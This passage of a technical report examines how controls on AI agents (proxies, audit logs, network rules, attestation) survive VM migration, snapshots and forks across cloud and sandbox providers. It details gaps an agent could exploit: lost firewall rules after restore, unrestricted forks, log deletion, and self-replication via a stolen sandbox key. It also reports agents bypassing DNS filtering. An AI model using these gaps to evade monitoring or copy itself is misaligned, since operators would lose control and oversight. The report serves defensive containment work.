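| All tasks | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |

The increase is small because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Time spent on local work, which excludes the model and other remote services, rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task. The number of steps also varied between runs, and the disk tasks took fewer steps with Airlock, which helps explain why they finished sooner. Large data transfers between the two VMs ran at less than half the speed of the single-VM setup, so an agent that moves a lot of data would slow down more.

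These times exclude Airlock's audit ledger, and the researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct. They argue that Airlock is secure based on its design, but did not test it with an agent that tried to escape. They leave versions for Intel's and AMD's processors to future work.

### Moving an Airlock pair

Abdollahi and colleagues do not report moving a pair to another host. What a move would require is an inference from the design:

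| Part | What a move would have to do |
|---|---|
| The two VMs | Move both together, since they communicate through memory on one host |
| Network card | Give the Airlock VM a new card, because the prototype controls a physical one directly; open connections would probably break |
| Disk | Copy the Airlock VM's storage, which includes the agent's files |
| Pairing | Have the destination's firmware check both measurements and connect the shared memory again |
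| Rules and credentials | Deliver them to the new Airlock VM after checking its attestation |

Identifying each VM by its measurement makes moving it easier, because the same software has the same measurement on any suitable host. An agent's VM that started on a host without a matching Airlock VM could not reach its files or the network.

However, a matching measurement does not show that the rules are the same. The user gives the Airlock VM its list of permitted websites and files after the VM has started, so the measurement that the agent's VM checks does not include this list. A destination could pair the agent with genuine Airlock software that has a looser list. The operator should therefore send the list again, or compare it with the original, before the agent resumes.

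Using a network card directly would make live migration difficult, for the same reasons as with other attached devices. A cold move is more realistic. The operator would stop the agent, start a new pair at the destination, verify the Airlock VM, give it the current rules and credentials, and then load the agent's files. The operator should also destroy the old Airlock VM because it still has the real credentials.

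### Tracekit Box: a proxy that signs its decisions

Airlock is designed for hosts that may be hostile. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) instead relies on a trusted host to control the agent. Each job runs in a microVM with no network card, and everything that leaves must pass through a program on the host. That program consults a separate signer, which decides whether to allow each action and signs a record of the decision.

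When the agent tries to reach a website, the host program looks up the address itself, so the agent cannot hide data in address lookups. The host program refuses addresses on private networks and those that cloud providers use to hand out machine credentials. If the site is not on the operator's list, the signer must still allow the request, and a person then has two minutes to approve it. Real API keys stay on the host, which adds each key only to requests for the services it belongs to. Changes to the project's code come back as a patch, and the signer decides on each file before the host writes any.

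If the signer stops responding, the host program refuses every new command and connection. The signer can also order the host program to pause or shut down the microVM. The host program checks for such an order every 2 seconds during the first minute and every 15 seconds after that, so the order can take that long to take effect.

All 13 of Ghosh's tests of the complete system passed, including one in which the agent's machine tried to send a key in the wrong part of a request. Tests with deliberately malformed input found nine faults, which have since been fixed. The worst could have sent a real key to another website while the signed record named only the permitted one, which illustrates that a central proxy is also a single place to attack. Ghosh did not measure the proxy's effect on speed or test it with a capable agent that was trying to get out.

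The first version cannot migrate a job at all. It has no snapshots, a stopped microVM cannot resume, and the signer has to be on the same host. Ghosh therefore did not test a move, and the following is again inference. A later version would have to move several things with the microVM:

- the list of permitted sites and any approvals a person has given;
- the real keys, and the record of which placeholder stands for which key;
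- the private key of the certificate authority that lets the proxy read some encrypted traffic, because programs in the microVM already trust it;
- the token that links the job to its signed record, which exists only in the host program's memory.

If the new host lacked these, most requests would fail, and the agent couldn't bypass the proxy without a network card. This is safer than a design in which a missing proxy leaves an open connection. But the destination's configuration determines whether the microVM gets a network card, and Tracekit Box has no hardware attestation to prove that configuration. Within one company, the operator could manage both hosts. Another company's host would need to attest its host program, its signer and the microVM's settings before it received any keys.

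### Leaving the gateway where it is

A gateway that runs on neither host avoids much of this, because it does not have to move when the agent does. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes such a gateway for tool calls. The gateway links every call to the person who most recently authorised the session and applies rules to the call's details. In the paper's tests, a filter for harmful content caught only half of the attacks, because the rest looked like ordinary requests, though the agent was not permitted to make them.

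After a move, the gateway's rules and records would stay in place, and the agent would need only a new identity that the gateway accepts. The new host would still have to block every route to the network except the one through the gateway. That single rule is easier to reapply and check than a full copy of the agent's policy, but it is tied to the host.

Keeping the credentials in the gateway limits the damage if a destination lacks that rule. The agent could then reach the open internet and send out any data in its own files, but it could not log in to the company's services without going through the gateway.

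## Keeping one audit log across several hosts

A gateway that stays in place while the agent moves keeps a single record of the agent's outside requests. That record omits what the agent did on the host itself, such as which files it deleted. Each host logs those events separately, so after a move an investigator has to join two logs, and the move may have damaged either of them.

### Where log entries disappear

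In the Linux audit system, the kernel records events, such as a program opening a file, according to rules that an administrator sets. Each entry waits in a queue until the audit daemon, a program on the same machine, writes it to disk. The queue holds 64 entries by default, according to the Linux manual page *auditctl(8)*. Grubb warns in *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)* that a burst of activity can overrun it, and an agent that unpacks a large archive could easily cause such a burst. By default, the kernel then prints a warning, and it counts the entries it discards. An administrator can make the kernel crash the machine instead, as *auditctl(8)* suggests for secure environments, but a crash on a shared host would stop every other workload too.

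The daemon also adds delays. According to the Linux manual page *auditd.conf(5)*, the daemon forces entries onto the disk only at intervals, and it can queue another 2,000 for programs that process them further, for example by sending them to a central server. If the daemon stops, the entries in that queue may go unprocessed.

In an orderly move these delays do little harm, because the source host keeps running and can finish logging after the agent has left. Entries are lost when the source crashes, or when an operator cuts its power to make sure the agent has stopped. An investigator would probably most want to read the entries from the last few seconds before the host went down.

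If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the guest kernel can keep an audit log as well. Live migration copies the log's queue and rules with the rest of the guest's memory. But an agent with administrator rights could switch this log off. An administrator can lock the audit settings until the next reboot, but this only slightly hinders an agent that can reboot the machine.

Containers can lose much more. Kubernetes stores what a container prints in files on the node, and Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture* explains that evicting a pod removes its containers and their logs. Moving an agent for routine maintenance can therefore delete its entire log. Long logs can lose older entries even without a move, because Kubernetes by default keeps only five files of up to 10 MiB per container. The usual command for reading them, `kubectl logs`, returns only the newest file.

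The Kubernetes documentation recommends keeping logs in a separate store that outlasts nodes and pods, but Kubernetes does not supply one. Operators commonly run a collector on every node to forward each log line to the store. The collector has to read the last lines before Kubernetes deletes the log file, so an operator should check that those lines have reached the store before evicting an agent's pod.

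### Matching entries from two hosts

Even if every entry survives, the two logs may not appear to describe the same agent. A process in a container has one process ID inside the container and another on the host. In an example from Reber, who wrote a kernel change for setting these IDs, a single process has ID 1 in the inner of two nested containers, 42 in the outer one and 31496 on the host.

To restore a process under its old process ID, CRIU sets the kernel's record of the last assigned ID to one below the old ID and then creates the process, as CRIU's *Pid restore* describes. The process therefore keeps its ID inside the container, but its ID on the host will usually change, because the new host assigns its own IDs and may already have used the old one. The cgroup, which some monitoring tools use to identify a container, also gets a new ID when the destination host creates it.

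Audit rules can break for the same reason. A rule can identify a process by its process number, or a file by the number its file system gives it, and on the destination host either number may refer to something else or to nothing. Rules that name a user or a program's path carry over better, but somebody still has to load them on the destination. If the administrator there has locked the audit settings, nobody can add a rule for the agent without rebooting the host.

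Matching is harder because the kernel does not keep track of containers. *RFC(V4): Audit Kernel Container IDs* (Briggs, 2019) proposed letting the orchestrator give each container an audit number. The container's processes would inherit the number, and the kernel would add it to their log entries. An orchestrator could then use one number for an agent on every host. The proposal had reached its eleventh version by January 2021. Salaün (2026) proposed adding a namespace's permanent number to some security log entries. The kernel never reuses that number, but each host's kernel assigns numbers independently, so the number would not identify an agent after it moved to another host.

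Clocks cause a different problem. Linux can keep a container's elapsed-time clocks consistent through a move, but not its date and time, according to the Linux manual page *time_namespaces(7)*. A restored container takes those from the destination. Suppose host B's clock is three seconds slow:

| True time | Host | Time in the log | Process number in the log | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:04 | A | 10:00:04 | 31496 | The agent reads a customer list |
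| 10:00:06 | B | 10:00:03 | 8120 | The agent connects to an unfamiliar website |

An investigator who sorts the entries by time would conclude that the agent connected before it had the list and so could not have sent it over that connection. Linux audit entries also carry a serial number, as a sample by Briggs shows, but each kernel numbers its own entries separately. Even on one host, events may be missing from an unbroken run of serial numbers, because the kernel may discard an event before numbering it.

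Two copies of an agent can also write under one name. By default, the audit daemon does not add the machine's name to its entries, so if a central store identifies agents only by pod name, the entries of two forks look like those of one busy agent. Adding the machine's name helps with containers, where the host keeps the log, but not with forked virtual machines that log from inside. Both copies of such a machine have the same machine name in memory, so the label has to come from outside the workload.

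### Hash chaining

A hash chain makes it possible to detect changes to a log and to put entries in order without relying on clocks. Each entry gets a hash, a short value that in practice changes whenever the input does. If $r_i$ is the text of entry $i$, its hash is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Because $h_{i-1}$ is part of the input, every hash depends on all the entries before it. If somebody changes entry 40, then $h_{40}$ and every later hash no longer match.

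However, anybody who controls the log can change it and recompute the hashes, or delete entries from the end and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) combines a hash chain with a secret key that the machine replaces after every entry, erasing the old one. An attacker who takes over the machine gets only the current key and cannot forge earlier entries. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) arranges the hashes in a tree so that an auditor can check a large log against an earlier commitment without reading all of it.

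A restored agent creates a harder case. Suppose an agent on host A has written entries 1 to 100, and host B restores a copy from a checkpoint saved at entry 90. If the log is part of the saved state, the copy has no entries after 90, so it writes its own entry 91:

| Entry | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | $h_{90}$ | $h_{90}$ (the same) |
| 91 | $h_{91} = H(h_{90}, r_{91})$ | $h'_{91} = H(h_{90}, r'_{91})$ |
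| 92–100 | $h_{92}$ to $h_{100}$ | Not yet written |

Both branches are valid. An investigator who has only B's log sees 91 entries in order and no sign of the agent's other actions. The fork becomes visible only when both branches reach the same verifier, which then has two different hashes for entry 91. A verifier that already holds $h_{100}$ can detect the problem as soon as B submits its first entry, because the next entry should be number 101.

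The verifier can show that the history split after entry 90, but not which copy the operator intended to run. It could also miss the split if both copies recorded identical text, so each entry should include the host's identity.

If host A has crashed and B's copy is a legitimate replacement, entries 91 to 100 still matter because they may include a payment missing from the restored agent's memory. The software should therefore keep them and continue from 101 with a note that the agent has returned to its state at entry 90. This requires storing the log outside the state that a rollback restores.

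### A signed handover record

Two hosts can continue one chain through a planned move if the source closes its part with a signed record and the destination starts from it. The following record is an illustration and does not come from any existing product:

| Field | Illustrative value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | refund-agent, copy 1 | Distinguishes this copy from any forks |
| Last entry number | 100 | Shows where the destination should continue |
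| Last entry hash | $h_{100}$ | Fixes everything the source recorded |
| Source | Host A, with its attestation report | Shows which machine wrote entries 1 to 100 |
| Destination | Host B, with its attestation report | Shows which machine may write entry 101 |
| Policy in force | Hash of the rules at entry 100 | Lets an investigator check that B applied the same rules |
| Clock readings | A: 10:00:05; B: 10:00:02 | Lets an investigator correct B's times |
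| Discarded entries | 0 | Reports any losses that A's kernel counted |
| Signatures | A and B | Shows that both hosts accepted the handover |

Host B then adds this record to the chain as entry 101. If a third host later presents a different entry 101, the verifier can reject it because the handover names B.

In a live migration, the agent keeps creating entries until the blackout, so the source gets the last hash only then. The blackout may last only 0.02 seconds, which is long enough to sign a record but may be too short to store it on an outside server. The destination could let the agent resume local work at once but block its outside connections until the server has the record.

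After a crash, nobody can sign for the source host. The operator can instead write a recovery record that starts from the last hash the verifier received and states that later entries may be missing.

### Airlock's agent ledger

Airlock, which runs an agent and its supervisor in separate confidential VMs, includes a working log of this kind for an agent on one host. Its agent ledger runs in the supervisor's VM, where the agent cannot reach it. Abdollahi and colleagues have it record:

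- every network or file policy that the supervisor's VM loads, with its hash, so that an investigator can trace each decision to the rules then in force;
- file requests and whether the policy allowed them;
- each new connection that the agent's sandbox opens, and its destination;
- each connection and address lookup that actually leaves the supervisor's VM.

The ledger records every time the agent creates, renames or deletes a file, but combines reads and writes into one record per open file. For outgoing traffic, it records details such as the destination but not the data sent. It doesn't record incoming traffic, or computations inside the agent's VM unless they involve a file or a connection.

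The ledger numbers the records, chains them with the SHA-256 hash function and groups them into two-second windows by default. For each window it sends one entry to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. The entry contains the range of record numbers, the latest hash in the chain and a Merkle root, which is a single hash computed from all the window's records. The service returns a signed receipt.

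The entry also contains the records themselves, up to 8 KiB. If the records from a busy window exceed that limit, the entry includes only a count of the rest. An attacker who later took over the supervisor's VM and deleted its local files could destroy the contents of those extra records, but could not hide that they had existed. When the agent is idle, the ledger still writes a "heartbeat" record every ten seconds, so an investigator can tell an idle agent from a ledger that has stopped working.

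Airlock opens a new HTTPS connection only after the outside service has stored a record of it, because a connection cannot be undone. File requests, plain HTTP requests and address lookups go ahead without waiting. An attacker who took over the supervisor's VM could therefore erase the last few seconds of records for these requests. An operator could narrow this gap by forbidding plain HTTP.

The ledger adds a modest delay, raising average task time from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, or about 4 percent. Each new HTTPS connection took 259 milliseconds longer on average, mostly because the outside service had a median response time of 213 milliseconds. A task opened 14.6 such connections on average, mainly to call the model, for a total delay of about 3.8 seconds. Recording file requests added 0.07 seconds per task, and only 0.16 seconds in a run with 236,000 requests. The full system was about 11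 percent slower than running everything in one VM without the ledger.

The researchers do not discuss what happens when the outside ledger service is unreachable. Because Airlock waits for the record, it cannot open new HTTPS connections, so the agent soon loses access to its model. This prevents unrecorded connections, but an outage could also halt every agent that depends on the service.

### One chain for each boot

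The outside service accepts entries from anyone who holds the right private key, so a valid entry shows which key was used but not which software wrote it. Airlock uses attestation to identify the software. When the supervisor's VM boots, it puts hashes of the key's certificate and of an identifier for that boot into its attestation report. The report becomes the first record in the chain, and every later entry identifies the same boot. An attacker who copies the report to the start of a forged chain fails because the forged entries have either the wrong key or the wrong boot.

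Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a booking website that checks whether a request comes from an agent under a known policy. To do this, the site could examine the records, policies and platform together.

Airlock's design does not specify what happens to the ledger when an agent moves between hosts. After a shutdown and restart on another host, the supervisor's VM has a new boot identifier and a new attestation report, so it has to start a new chain. Airlock also gives each sandbox and boot a separate collection in the outside service. An agent that moves three times therefore leaves four chains with nothing linking them, and an investigator who found the first and the last might not look for the others. Starting each new chain with a handover record that contains the previous collection's name and last hash would connect them.

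The new VM also needs a key that the outside service accepts. Copying the old key is convenient but lets both VMs write valid entries. It would be safer to register a new key for the destination and withdraw the old one once the source has closed its chain.

In a future version with live migration, the boot identifier and the key would move in memory, so the chain could continue without a break. But the report at the start of the chain would still describe the old host, as with AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs. The supervisor's VM would have to request a new report after every move and add it to the chain.

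If somebody forked a running VM, both copies would have the same key and boot identifier and would send entries with overlapping record numbers to the same collection. The outside service would then be the common verifier the fork example needs, but it would probably accept both sets of entries, so someone would still have to check for overlapping record numbers.

### What each technique can prove

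An investigator wants to establish that nobody altered an entry unseen, that no entry is missing, and that each entry belongs to the right workload. No single technique supplies all of these:

| Technique | No unseen alterations | No missing entries | Right workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chaining | Yes, if the investigator has a trustworthy later hash | Reveals gaps in the middle, but not a missing end | No |
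| Outside append-only storage | Keeps the later hash and stored records out of an attacker's reach | Reveals a missing end once the storage has the later entries; heartbeats reveal silence | Shows only which key wrote an entry |
| Attestation | No | Shows which recording software started, but not that it recorded everything | Yes, but the evidence about the host goes out of date after a move |

Completeness is the hardest property to establish. Chaining and outside storage protect an entry only after a program has written it. If the kernel discards an event from a full queue, the event never enters the chain, and the chain shows no sign that it is missing. Airlock does better because the agent's file and network requests have to pass through the program that records them. But this depends on that program staying uncompromised, which attestation cannot guarantee.

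Operators can at least measure accidental losses. The Kubernetes documentation includes a test container that prints a running count and the time once a second. An operator could run it on one host, move it the same way as an agent, and then read the central log. A gap in the count means entries were lost, a return to an earlier number means the container resumed from an old state, and two interleaved sequences mean a second copy is running.

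## What deployed systems and incident reports show

An operator who plans a move can prepare the destination and check the log afterwards. In a public cloud, though, the provider usually decides when a virtual machine moves, and the operator may only find out later. Sandbox services built for agents let the operator decide when to pause and resume, but the provider still picks the host.

### Who decides when a cloud machine moves

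Google's Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines, moves a running machine to another host, a process called live migration, when its current host needs maintenance or a security update or the hardware seems about to fail. Compute Engine notifies the machine shortly beforehand, waits, then chooses a destination in the same zone. An agent's harness could use the notice to finish a payment or send its log. Customers can turn off live migration in a machine's settings, but Compute Engine then stops the machine during maintenance.

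Amazon gives less warning on its Dedicated Hosts, which are physical servers reserved for one customer. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts now supports live migration-based host maintenance* (2024) says customers need not do anything before, during or after a move. According to the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *How host maintenance works for Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts*, Amazon moves the virtual machines within 24 hours and notifies the customer afterwards. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Maintenance Help Page* promises advance notice of planned stops and reboots. This difference in notice is reasonable for most customers, because a stop interrupts their programs and a live migration barely does.

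On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a live migration typically pauses the machine for no more than 5 seconds, and over 90 percent of machines are eligible. According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China, customers get no notification of these moves in the Azure portal, though they can query for a list of them. Customers who rent a whole host can schedule maintenance themselves. In an early version of this feature, Microsoft let them control updates for up to 35 days.

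Customers can't install a proxy or monitor on a cloud provider's host, and one they run inside the rented machine moves with it, so the lack of notice matters less than it might seem. The operator is more likely to lose track of which hosts the agent has used than to lose the proxy or monitor. Google helps by recording each migration in the customer's logs.

Google also says that the machine's clock appears to jump forward by up to 5 seconds after the blackout, and that a program inside the machine corrects the clock for longer blackouts. The blackout therefore counts toward the expiry of any lease the agent holds, unless the agent has tampered with that program. Google says the old host forwards the machine's traffic until the network has registered the machine's new location, so a stop command sent over the network should still arrive.

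### Accelerators and confidential machines

Machines with accelerators usually have to stop rather than migrate live, because their state is hard to move. Google gives 60 minutes' notice for most graphics processors but 10 minutes for three machine types (A4X, A4 and A3 Ultra). An operator who runs both an agent and its model on one of those three types has 10 minutes to save the agent's work. Azure excludes its N series, the machines with graphics processors, from live migration.

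Google offers live migration for confidential VMs only on two machine types that use AMD's SEV. All its other confidential VMs have to stop for maintenance. The five failures that Paradžik and colleagues found in SEV-SNP all require migration, so Google's routine maintenance should not expose customers to them. A VM can query a Google server to find out whether a stop is coming.

Petri's *Confidential Live Migration Enables Secure Azure VM Transfers without Reboots* describes a Microsoft feature that moves confidential VMs between attested hosts while they keep running. Customers need a new attestation report after each move, so they have to find out when a VM has moved.

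### When a paused agent wakes up

E2B lets an operator pause an agent with its files and memory intact and resume it later. According to E2B's *Sandbox persistence*, a paused sandbox remains until somebody kills it. According to E2B's *How long does a sandbox live?*, a sandbox can run continuously for up to 1 hour on the cheapest plan and 24 hours on the next. Pausing and resuming the sandbox resets this limit, so the limit does not restrict an agent's total running time.

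Each sandbox also has a timeout, 5 minutes by default. When it runs out, E2B kills the sandbox unless the operator has chosen to pause it instead. Operators who choose pausing can also turn on auto-resume, which is off by default. With auto-resume, E2B resumes the paused sandbox whenever a web request or a command from the operator's software arrives, and lets it run for at least another 5 minutes.

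Reading a file counts as such a command. If an operator pauses an agent with auto-resume because it is behaving oddly, then opens its log file through E2B's software to find out what happened, the sandbox wakes and the agent can carry on. A stranger who visits a web page that the sandbox was serving would also wake it.

A pause can also fail if the host is still saving an earlier snapshot of the same sandbox. E2B may then refuse the request, and the sandbox keeps running. When the timeout triggers the pause, E2B retries for up to about two minutes, and the agent runs past its limit in the meantime. An emergency script should therefore check that the sandbox has paused. Killing the sandbox is more final, but the operator loses whatever was in memory.

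An operator who wants to keep a sandbox's memory as evidence can take a snapshot before killing the sandbox. The agent keeps running after E2B takes the snapshot, so the operator should kill the sandbox immediately afterwards. E2B's *Sandbox snapshots* notes that one snapshot can start many new sandboxes. The snapshot is therefore also a working copy of the agent, and the operator should restrict who can start it.

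Modal, another sandbox provider, puts expiry dates on saved copies. According to Modal's *Snapshots*, snapshots that include memory expire after 7 days by default, and those with only files expire after 30. Modal's *Sandbox memory snapshots* adds that if somebody restores a memory snapshot and saves it again, the new snapshot expires when the old one would have. Repeated saving therefore can't extend the life of a saved agent, whereas with E2B it can. Modal has no command that lists all of a customer's file snapshots, so an operator who has not kept a list could miss some when trying to delete every copy.

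### A new pod with an old agent's memory

Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's hosted version of Kubernetes, has a feature for saving pods that is separate from the alpha feature in Kubernetes itself. Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox environments with Pod snapshots* describes using it to pause a long-running agent or move it to another node. The tutorial's test program prints a rising count. GKE takes a snapshot after the count reaches 17, and a second sandbox continues from 18. The tutorial's settings let the original keep running after the snapshot, so the example creates a fork, with two copies running. To move an agent instead, the operator needs the setting that stops the original.

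When somebody creates a pod, GKE automatically restores the most recent matching snapshot, if there is one. This makes large programs start faster, but it could surprise an operator who deletes a misbehaving agent and creates a replacement from the same template. If the snapshot policy covers the whole template, the new pod can start with the old agent's memory.

Operators can prevent this by grouping snapshots by sandbox, so that each sandbox resumes only from its own. Agent Sandbox's *Snapshots*, the guide to an open-source Kubernetes project for running agents, recommends this grouping, but it also describes starting a whole pool of sandboxes from one prepared snapshot. Every sandbox in the pool would then start with any permission or key in that snapshot's memory.

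Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots* lists what changes in a restored pod:

- Firewall rules that somebody set inside the pod with the usual Linux tools, `iptables` and `nftables`, are not in the snapshot.
- The pod gets a new IP address and hostname, and GKE closes its outside connections.
- The operator has to re-create encryption keys and certificates made before the snapshot.
- Environment variables in the program's memory keep their old values. The new values are in a separate file that the program has to read.

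The missing firewall rules matter most for containment because some operators use such rules to force all of an agent's traffic through a proxy in the same pod. If nothing sets the rules again after a restore, that traffic could bypass the proxy. A network policy stored in the cluster is safer because Kubernetes applies it from outside the pod.

Before restoring memory from a snapshot, GKE checks that the new pod has the same security settings as the old one. It does not compare most labels, a weakness shared with the Kubernetes proposal, but an operator can require the snapshot's labels to match the new pod's. If the operator saves only the files, GKE does not compare the security settings either.

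Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Pod snapshots* explains that GKE snapshots leave out files that come from a ConfigMap, the Kubernetes object for storing configuration centrally. This can help the operator, since a restored pod should get the current version of any agent rules kept in a ConfigMap. The harness would still have to reread the file, because its restored memory contains the old rules.

### Network rules and keys in the sandbox services

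E2B allows outbound internet access by default. If the operator restricts it, a firewall outside the sandbox applies the rules. E2B can also keep API keys outside the sandbox, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests, as Docker's proxy does. E2B's proxy looks up the current value of a stored key for each request, so a resumed agent does not go back to using an old key.

The proxy can add keys to encrypted requests only if programs in the sandbox trust its certificate. Each E2B host generates its own certificate, so the certificate may change when a sandbox resumes on another host. E2B installs the new certificate on every resume, but programs that loaded the old one at startup reject the proxy until they load the new one. The agent loses some connections in the meantime, which is better than sending requests unchecked.

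An operator who changes the network rules of a running E2B sandbox has to send the complete set, because an update replaces all the old rules. An update meant to add one site could remove every restriction the operator left out of it. E2B's firewall has to accept a connection before it can decide whether to block it, so a forbidden connection can look successful from inside the sandbox. A test of the new rules has to check for a reply from the website.

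The providers' rules differ most on forking. E2B's *Sandbox forking* describes a command that creates up to 100 running copies at once, each with its own ID and timeout. It lists files, processes and memory among what a fork inherits, but does not mention network rules. Because E2B allows open network access by default, an operator should check that a fork has kept its network restrictions before giving it work.

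Vercel's *Fork a named sandbox* describes a command that copies the source's network policy, timeout and environment variables. On Blaxel, a smaller provider, a fork inherits the source sandbox's network settings only if the source still exists. Otherwise, the fork uses the configuration stored with the snapshot, which does not include them. An operator who deletes a misbehaving agent and later starts a copy from its snapshot to investigate could therefore run it without the original's network restrictions.

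Modal, like E2B, lets sandboxes connect to any public address by default. Modal's *Networking and security* describes how users can block these connections entirely or limit them to listed addresses or websites.

### Telling a lost control from a bypassed one

Operators and outside investigators published several reports in 2026 about agents that got past their controls. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each reported on the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI reported on an agent that had got past DNS filtering, a control on which internet names a program can look up. An agent can get past a filter without changing hosts, so a bypass is not by itself evidence of a fault in migration. An investigator would have to compare the agent's movements with the rules on each host:

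| What to check | The agent got around a working control | The control was lost in a move |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on the agent's host at the time | The right rule was in force | The rule was missing or out of date |
| When the failure began | At any time | When the agent arrived, or later |
| The same request from the previous host | It would probably succeed there too | The old host would block it |
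| Repair | A stronger control | Rebuilding the control before the agent resumes |

The wrong SELinux label in Podman is a documented case of a restore that weakened a container's restrictions, though it did not involve an agent. A similar failure with an agent could easily go unreported. If the agent never tries anything the missing rule would have blocked, nothing looks wrong. If it does, the operator may blame a badly written rule, especially if nobody told them the machine had moved. The cloud provider has the record of the move, and the customer knows what the agent was allowed to do, so neither can identify the cause without the other's information.

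Disclosure is also selective. An attack on another company is hard to keep quiet because the victim can report it, whereas a company that finds a missing firewall rule on its own servers can fix it without telling anyone. A detailed report can show that a control failed, and sometimes why, but published reports cannot show how often controls fail or that an unreported kind of failure is rare. An outside investigator makes a report more credible, but usually depends on the company for the logs.

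### Copies that an agent makes itself

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on capabilities they would need to copy themselves to other computers. In controlled settings, success rates rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. The 60 percent figure is not the chance that an agent would escape. If a full attempt required four such steps, each with an independent 60 percent chance of success, it would succeed about 13 percent of the time ($0.6^4$). An agent that could retry failed steps would succeed more often.

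An operator who migrates an agent prepares the destination, but an agent that copies itself without permission does this itself. If it copies its files to a computer it has broken into, no orchestrator has a record of the copy, so none reapplies the policy. The agent also chooses what to copy, so it could leave out the approval rules in its harness.

Cutting off model access still works on such a copy, unless the agent has also copied the model or switched to another one. Careful migration software does little to help, because the agent never uses it. The operator has to rely on controls that keep the agent from reaching other computers, and on services that reject its credentials if it does.

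An agent might also copy itself through the operator's own tools. For example, if it found the operator's E2B key, it could request 100 forks with the ordinary command, and E2B would treat the request as the operator's. These copies would be easier to find than one on a stranger's computer, because they would be in the operator's account. To stop them, the operator should first revoke the key so that the agent cannot create more, and then kill every sandbox the operator did not start.
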